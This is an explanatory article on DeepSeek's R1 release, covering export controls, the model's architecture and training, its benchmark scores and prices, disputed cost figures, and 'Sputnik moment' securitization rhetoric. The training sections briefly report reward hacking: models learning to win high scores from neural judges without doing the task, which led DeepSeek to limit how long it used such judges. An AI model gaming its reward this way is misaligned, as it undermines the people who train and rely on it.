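# The DeepSeek release of January 2025 as a "Sputnik moment" for AI

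## What happened in January 2025, and what is a "Sputnik moment"?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly cost far less to build, and was free to download. In the same week the new Trump administration unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion programme to keep the United States dominant in AI. On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote online that R1 was AI's Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported that early on Monday DeepSeek's app topped the App Store chart and investors expected shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to open more than 10% down. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day. By Wednesday 29 January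 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, was warning that China must not be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. By 2021 Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project, and he reportedly acquired 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, before the United States restricted sales to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research firm that would pursue AGI and stay out of the fund's financial business. On 17 July 2023 it spun the firm off as DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou with Liang as chief executive.

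High-Flyer owned and funded the new company. Venture capitalists had been reluctant to invest because they doubted that they could cash out quickly, and DeepSeek said in 2024 that it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to commercialise. It hired many of its researchers straight from Chinese universities. DeepSeek therefore had a rich parent, a stock of good chips and no pressing need to sell anything. This is an unusual position for an AI start-up, and it is relevant to claims about how cheaply DeepSeek worked. The company had been publishing models since November 2023, and it built R1 on one called V3, which it had released a month earlier.

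### Models, weights and chips

R1 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers inside it, which engineers call parameters or weights. Under the US government's legal definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), weights "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs".

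Training is the process that sets a model's weights. Developers start with random numbers, feed in an enormous amount of text, have the model predict each next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for all of it before any customer uses the model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs very little per answer, but that cost recurs with every question. A model can therefore be cheap to train but expensive to run, or the reverse. People who called R1 "cheap" in January 2025 were sometimes referring to training and sometimes to inference.

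R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a hard mathematical problem, it may write pages of working, including false starts, before giving a short result. Writing out the steps helps a good deal in mathematics and programming. It also moves some of the expense from training the model to running it, because every line of working takes computing power to produce.

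R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone may download the trained weights and run them. DeepSeek released it under the very permissive MIT licence, which lets others modify the model and build products on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sold access to its leading models but kept their weights private. Hetzner's article called R1 "fully open-source", which is a slight overstatement. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of its methods but not the training data, so outsiders could run R1 but not rebuild it exactly. Publishing the weights is hard to undo, because neither the company nor any government can recall them once thousands of people have copies.

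The arithmetic behind all this runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The computing power used to train or run a model is usually called compute, and it is counted in chips, chip-hours or single operations. A chip's value for AI depends on more than how fast it calculates. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters a lot. A chip running a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast calculation. American export rules, and Nvidia's responses to them, have focused on these features.

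### The chip rules as they stood

Chip export controls are US Commerce Department rules that require a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims in the rules: to cut China off from the chips it would need for the future of AI, to stop it from buying or making substitutes, and to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips there. The third aim partly conflicts with the first, and much of what happened after 2022 consisted of Nvidia designing chips that it could still sell to China under the rules.

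The first big set of rules came on 7 October 2022 and covered the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia slowed the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second to get them under the threshold, and chips of this kind still supported serious AI development. The H800, which DeepSeek used for its language model, came out in March 2023, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for about seven months before the rules changed again.

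On 17 October 2023 the department set new thresholds based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its performance per unit of area. A slower link no longer exempted a chip, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. In November Nvidia announced another set of chips for China, of which the H20 was the most important. The H20 is a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which makes it better suited to running models than training them. Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence when DeepSeek released R1.

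A third round of export controls dealt mainly with the supply chain. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the controls, dates it to 2 December 2024. The round restricted sales of more kinds of chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The department also added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign firms and people to whom Americans may not sell listed goods without a licence.

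The AI Diffusion Rule came out on 15 January 2025, five days before R1 and in the last week of the Biden administration. It was meant to stop Chinese companies that could not buy chips at home from buying or renting them in third countries. The rule therefore covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

- The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licences.
- Most other countries needed them, and faced a ceiling on the total computing power they could import.
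- China, Russia, North Korea and some others could expect a refusal.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those that developers keep private and that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This control did not cover open-weight models.

None of this came in time to affect R1. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's briefing for exporters, gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for public comments on the rule, and the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. The December 2024 round also came too late to have had much effect. Arguments about how export controls affected R1 are therefore about the rules of 2022 and 2023.

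### Sputnik, and the phrase

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, an aluminium ball 22 inches across containing a beeping radio beacon, into orbit. Both superpowers had openly announced satellite plans for an international scientific programme then under way, but Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, finds that only the word hysteria begins to describe the American mood the next day. Some of the fear was about prestige and some was military. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* describes a widespread belief that a country able to launch a satellite could probably land nuclear missiles on American soil. It was also alarming that Sputnik 1 weighed 183 pounds, while the first satellite of the American programme, Vanguard, was to weigh 3.5. In November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. In December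 the White House invited the press to watch a Vanguard test, and the rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames. The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958. On 7 February the government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, whose own *The Sputnik surprise* traces the agency's origin directly to the satellite. President Eisenhower signed the act creating the space agency NASA on 29 July, and on 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Launius nevertheless calls the technological gap that Americans saw in 1957 an illusion.

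A Sputnik moment is an event that persuades a country it is falling behind a rival and must respond. In Melina's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment?'*, Launius called it "a trigger mechanism" and added that even the original Sputnik moment took a while to build up.

Andreessen was using an already common phrase. Energy Secretary Steven Chu applied it to China's gains in high-technology manufacturing in November 2010, as Physics Today's *US risks losing its high-tech lead, says Energy Secretary Chu* (2010) reported. Obama (2011), in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, used it on 25 January 2011 to ask for money for research and clean energy. In October 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called a Chinese hypersonic missile test "very close" to a Sputnik moment, according to Axios' *Top general* (2021). The phrase had also been applied to AI before, with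 China as the country shocked by a rival's advance. CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) used it for the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, at the Chinese board game Go, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later did the same in the book *AI Superpowers*.

Many of these moments came to little. *Do sputnik moments spur educational reform?*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar of political rhetoric, points out that Obama's speech started no lasting debate and that the education research agency he wanted was never created.

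### Securitization

Calling an event a "Sputnik moment" can lead to a space programme or to nothing, and the concept of securitization helps describe what happens between the use of the label and the outcome. Scholars of international relations use the word for presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in 1998. On their account, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody successfully argues that it is one. This requires a speaker with some authority, a threat, something precious that the threat endangers, and an audience. People tend to forget the audience, but if a senator declares an emergency and colleagues and voters are unconvinced, the issue's status does not change.

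E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes this as a scale. At one end, an issue has not reached public debate. In the middle, it is an ordinary political issue that parties argue over and governments fund. At the far end, people treat it as a matter of survival, and governments can then take steps that would normally look undemocratic.

Securitization theory can't establish whether the threat is real, because a speaker can securitize a genuine danger or an imaginary one by the same steps. It is useful for tracing how the story of a race became widely accepted, but not for finding out whether there was a race.

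Eisenhower tried to keep the reaction to Sputnik measured, calling the satellite "one small ball in the air". Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on 25 November 1957 into the state of American defence and space programmes, and the subcommittee blamed the president and the Republican Party. Launius thinks Johnson was truly worried but also saw a political opportunity and took it. Critics of American schools also used Sputnik to argue for more rigorous teaching. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested that an education bill would have a better chance if its sponsors promoted it as a defence measure, and they renamed it the National Defense Education Act.

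*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, applies the same theory to AI. It treats talk of existential and systemic risk as a securitizing move that brings in political attention, authority and regulatory resources. It also rightly argues that the theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda much better than what governments do next. Their response depends on local institutions, and in China officials tend to handle a threat as a problem of social stability and national development.

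The American government had been treating Chinese AI as a security problem for more than two years when DeepSeek released R1. From the start, the Commerce Department justified its controls on advanced AI chips on national security grounds, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology.

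## What had DeepSeek built, and why was it cheap?

R1 is V3 with further training, so it was cheap mostly because V3 was. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the further training. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The papers give enough detail for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic.

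Three features of V3 matter most for cost. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the calculation needed, its compressed attention memory makes long answers cheaper to produce, and its 8-bit arithmetic lets each chip do more calculations in the same time.

### Mixture of experts

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 passes each token through 61 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the token on its own. In an ordinary "dense" model, each token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides the feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

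Each of 58 layers in V3 has 257 experts. One of them processes every token. The model scores how well the token matches each of the other 256, picks the top eight, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, on any one token.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the company, estimates that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. V3 has more parameters but needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because all 671 billion parameters have to be available in case the next token uses them.

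With this design, if too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips have a queue while others sit idle. Developers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small handicap or bonus that affected only whether it was picked, and adjusted it after every training step according to how busy the expert had been.

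The second problem is that the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send each other data, and the H800's links were deliberately slow. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as calculation. Its engineers wrote scheduling software so that the chips could do both at once, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the data transfers, and limited each token to at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

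### The compressed memory

Attention depends on two lists of numbers for each earlier token. The "key" helps the model work out whether that token is relevant to the current one, and the "value" holds the information to pass on. Recalculating these for every new token would be wasteful, so models store them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it again to produce the next one. This is a particular burden for reasoning models, because they write so much.

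V3 has 128 attention heads working in parallel, each with its own key and value for every token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, so storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed list of 512 numbers from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position. At two bytes per number, storing these 576 numbers in each of the 61 layers takes about 70 kilobytes per token.

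Zhao and colleagues compare this with 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, which already saves memory by having several heads share keys and values. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. At that length, the cache takes about 2.3 gigabytes with V3's method and 17 gigabytes with Llama's, so the same chips can serve many more users.

Working with compressed keys and values takes extra calculation. According to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, attention in V3 takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches roughly 5,000 tokens. In the smaller Llama 3 70B, that happens at around 50,000 tokens.

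### 8-bit arithmetic

The third way DeepSeek cut V3's training cost was to use less precise numbers. It did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format it used as its baseline. This halves the memory each number needs and in theory doubles the speed.

Errors can build up in 8-bit calculations. An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so a single very large number in a batch can stretch the scale until the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled its numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the results of 8-bit multiplications, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, its engineers regularly moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. They kept attention and a few other sensitive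 operations in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

DeepSeek had already used the experts and the compressed attention in V2, earlier in 2024. It described V3's 8-bit training as the first demonstration of the method on an extremely large model.

### R1-Zero

V3 was a good general model but only moderately good at mathematics. It scored 39.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. DeepSeek's first attempt to turn V3 into a reasoning model was R1-Zero, trained entirely by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts it to make the rewarded attempts more likely.

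DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been trained only to predict text, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. In mathematics the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against tests. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, with a separate reward for laying out the working and the answer in the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the working itself. It also chose not to use a second neural network as the judge, because in long training runs a model tends to learn to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task properly, a problem known as reward hacking.

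The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The software samples a group of G answers, gives each a reward r, and calculates an "advantage" A for answer number i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model gives four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the correct answer, including its working, more likely and the tokens of the other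 three less likely.

If three of the four answers had been right, each of them would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success counts for much more than a routine one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why the quality of V3 mattered so much. A weak base model fails nearly every hard problem on every attempt, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no correct answers to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making the method work lies in getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

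In the real run, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question, used 32 questions per step, and trained for 10,400 steps. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, DeepSeek capped how much a single update could gain from changing an answer's probability and penalized the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

Comparing answers within a group also saved money because it didn't require a second model. The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually needs one of about the same size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. In the supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek argues that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later discard what it has written. In DeepSeek's small-scale comparison, however, the older algorithm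 did nearly as well after careful tuning, so the main benefit of the new one was that it cost less and was easier to use.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%.) Its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model began to go back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it how.

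DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment", and the phrase spread widely. There are two reasons to be a little careful with it. The model used the word "wait" much more often after step 8,000, but DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an answer at step 8,200, so the extra room may explain some of the late increase. V3-Base had also been trained on a lot of mathematical text, including many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning selected and strengthened habits that the base model already showed occasionally. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose, but OpenAI soon alleged that DeepSeek had deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

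The basic method also works outside DeepSeek. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes an early test at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The researchers there applied similar training to a model with only 7 billion parameters, using 8,000 mathematics problems, and published the results five days after R1 came out. The model's AIME score doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, and it too began to write longer answers and check itself. The researchers used the older algorithm, which again suggests that the choice of algorithm was not the crucial part.

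### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these problems with a four-stage training process.

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and trained V3-Base to imitate them.
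2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and trained V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed automatic checks with neural judges of helpfulness and safety. It used the judges of helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

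The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. R1 is barely better than R1-Zero at this kind of mathematics, and it is worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and a test of graduate-level science. The extra stages mostly made the model more usable. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' responses to general requests, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1.

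These stages also gave R1's reasoning the friendly first-person tone that charmed many users in January 2025. Guo and colleagues warn that this tone mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and could lead people to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The smaller models had a fair part of R1's ability and could run without a large server.

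### The scores

On release day, DeepSeek (2025) advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", then the best reasoning model OpenAI sold to developers. These are some of the scores behind the claim.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
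| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 were level in mathematics and competitive programming, but R1 was clearly behind on obscure facts and editing code. DeepSeek published 11 scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six, although two of those six are different measures of the same programming contests. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish comparisons that flatter them, but thought the two were comparable for most purposes.

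Some evidence of R1's quality came from people with no stake in the result. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted the rankings for the style of the answers.

### The prices

DeepSeek charged developers who used R1 $0.55 per million tokens of input, or $0.14 if its servers had recently processed the same text, and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's price pages for *o1 Preview* and *o1* both list $15 for input and $60 for output, about 27 times as much. A 1,000-token question that took 10,000 tokens to work through and answer would cost a little over two cents with R1 and about 62 cents with o1, if both wrote the same amount.

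R1 was also cheaper than good models that did not reason at length. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, at $3 and $15. Taboga adds that the open weights limited R1's price, since any company could rent chips and offer the same model.

V3's design makes R1 cheap to run, but it can't by itself explain a 27-fold difference in price. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to profit margins, with OpenAI charging far more than its costs and DeepSeek charging close to its own. If that's right, the price comparison that impressed so many people in January 2025 was weaker evidence about engineering than it seemed.

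### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek calculated its famous training cost for V3 from GPU hours. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800 GPU hours, so the main training run of 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. DeepSeek added the hours for two shorter phases and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. It used the same price to calculate R1's training cost.

| Phase | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
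|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Training V3 and R1 cost about $5.87 million in total, of which R1 accounted for only 5%. The R1 figure was not available in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million, but had to guess how many answers DeepSeek sampled. The $5.6 million figure that circulated that month covered V3 alone, though people often didn't distinguish between the two stages of training.

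The V3 figure is believable on technical grounds. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done this in under two weeks at their theoretical top speed, but the run took about 55 days. The chips therefore ran at roughly 23% of capacity. Epoch AI calls that unspectacular and finds it puzzling that the run cost as much as it did.

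DeepSeek calculated a final-run cost, which is the price of the chip-hours that went into the released model. The V3 report states that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which remove or change one component to see what difference it makes. The total also omits staff costs. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek had its own cluster, so the total doesn't show what it paid for the chips. The $294,000 for R1 similarly leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trial runs of a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

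## How much of a surprise was it?

In January 2025 people commonly claimed that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The $6 million covers only V3's final training run, while the billions are what American companies spend on everything, including data centres, staff and failed experiments. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares this to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

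### One training run against another

It is fairer to compare the cost of V3's training run with the costs of other single runs. Taboga quotes estimates for three of these from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The fourth figure comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to be more exact. The table's range of $20–50 million is an interpretation of that phrase.

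| Model | Released | Training run | Multiple of V3's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $79 million | 14 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $192 million | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $20–50 million | 4–9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $170 million | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million | 1 |

Sonnet is the best comparison because it was still a leading model in January 2025, when GPT-4 was nearly two years old. Amodei thought Sonnet remained well ahead of V3 at real-world coding. The Llama figure is harder to interpret because Llama needs only about ten times as much arithmetic per token as V3. Much of the 30-fold gap must therefore come from something else, such as the amount of training text, how efficiently the chips ran, or the price per chip-hour that the Stanford estimate assumed.

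None of these numbers comes from audited accounts. Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure at face value, but pointed out that outsiders can check V3's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Still, the saving was probably between fourfold and thirtyfold, far less than the several hundredfold implied by the popular claim.

### The chips behind the run

DeepSeek also had far more hardware than it used for V3's final run. Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips alone at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost $41 million, about seven times the widely quoted $5.6 million.

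The estimate of 50,000 chips is quite uncertain. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s, at least some of which were apparently still on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that this was a misunderstanding of the total for all three chip types. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and later corrected it.

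Amodei got the number from SemiAnalysis, so his use of it doesn't corroborate it. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that SemiAnalysis was generally well sourced on semiconductors but that DeepSeek had confirmed none of it. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 of the restricted H100s.

Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. This is a bit generous, since by his own estimate the big American companies had two or three times as many chips. But even the 20,000 H800s and H100s would be worth about $400 million at his price per chip. DeepSeek was a well-equipped company, though the $6 million figure made it look like a side project to many people.

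### Was the saving on trend?

Amodei also argued that a saving of this size was to be expected. He starts from the scaling curve, which relates a model's capability to the money spent training it. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips shift the curve, so an idea that doubles efficiency lets a developer train the 40% model for $5 million. Companies find such improvements regularly and usually spend the savings on a better model, so training budgets keep rising even as the cost of reaching any given capability falls.

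His calculation for V3 has three steps.

1. The cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year.
2. Sonnet and GPT-4o were up to a year old, so an equally good model should now cost three or four times less to train.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by about as much as halving the training budget would make it. That gives another factor of two, for a total of about eight.

If Sonnet cost $45 million, an eightfold reduction gives almost exactly V3's $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than expected from the trend, which is why Amodei called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

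The dates in step 2 slightly favour his conclusion. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei himself described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, a fourfold annual fall cuts costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. His team's 2020 estimate was a 1.68-fold improvement a year from algorithms alone, excluding hardware, and he guessed that the full rate had since reached about four. He also chose the factor of two for V3's weakness by judgement and called it generous to DeepSeek. The next table shows how much these choices matter, assuming Sonnet cost $30 million.

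| Assumptions | Expected saving | On-trend cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's: fourfold a year, a full year, V3 twofold behind | 8 times | $3.8 million |
| Same, but 7–10 months | 4.5–6.3 times | $4.7–6.7 million |
| Fourfold a year, 7–10 months, V3 as good as Sonnet | 2.2–3.2 times | $9.4–13.4 million |
| 1.68-fold a year, 7–10 months, V3 twofold behind | 2.7–3.1 times | $9.7–11.1 million |

V3's actual cost of $5.6 million is in the middle of this range. On the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek, V3 cost a bit less than half of what the trend predicted, or a quarter if Sonnet cost $50 million. That would be very good engineering, but it wouldn't overturn the economics of the industry.

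Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to argue for tighter chip controls. He therefore had a commercial reason to play down DeepSeek's models and a political one to present China as a serious rival, and the essay does both. But Patel and colleagues support his argument. They also cite estimates of fourfold annual progress, and they expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025, though they credit DeepSeek with reaching V3's combination of cost and ability first.

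### Matching o1

The trend calculation is about V3, and the case for surprise is stronger for R1. OpenAI had announced o1 only in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later a Chinese company, working under export controls, had a model with similar scores and published a method for making one. Patel and colleagues, who dismiss much of the excitement about DeepSeek, call catching up this quickly "objectively impressive", especially for a company with fewer resources.

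Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he thought essentially replicated o1 and was much less interesting than V3 as engineering. He argued that training models to reason was new, so developers were still spending little on it, and going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore catch up for a while, until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions on reasoning training. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 fits this account well.

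R1 also wasn't the only model to catch up. A month earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a cheaper reasoning model that beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported. R1 had matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had already published results for its upcoming o3, which was well ahead of both.

This explains how DeepSeek could catch up, but it doesn't show that people expected it to. Amodei's essay also leaves out R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained to reason without any worked examples. Researchers took a lot from that method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have inspired almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. That influence suggests R1 did more than repeat what the field already knew.

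### Who was surprised?

A capability surprise occurs when a developer shows it can do something most observers did not yet expect of it, so the size of the surprise depends on the observer. Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the likely leader in China for more than a year, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months. Amodei said that V3 should have made people take notice in December, and that Anthropic had.

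Even these specialists saw something new in the release. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too, which he called a milestone. In his view, the cost reduction was expected, but no Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate one before.

Investors and politicians were much more surprised, and they were reacting to old information. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure with V3 in December, but Taboga finds that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. Amodei suspects that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, an interface choice that had little to do with the underlying model. He also thinks some people connected a cheap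 model from China with a stereotype about cheap Chinese goods. Google's reasoning model was even cheaper but got very little of this attention.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

R1 would be a smaller achievement if DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a form of distillation that OpenAI's terms of service forbid. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether it had soon after the release. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. The companies were relying on their own records, which outsiders can't examine.

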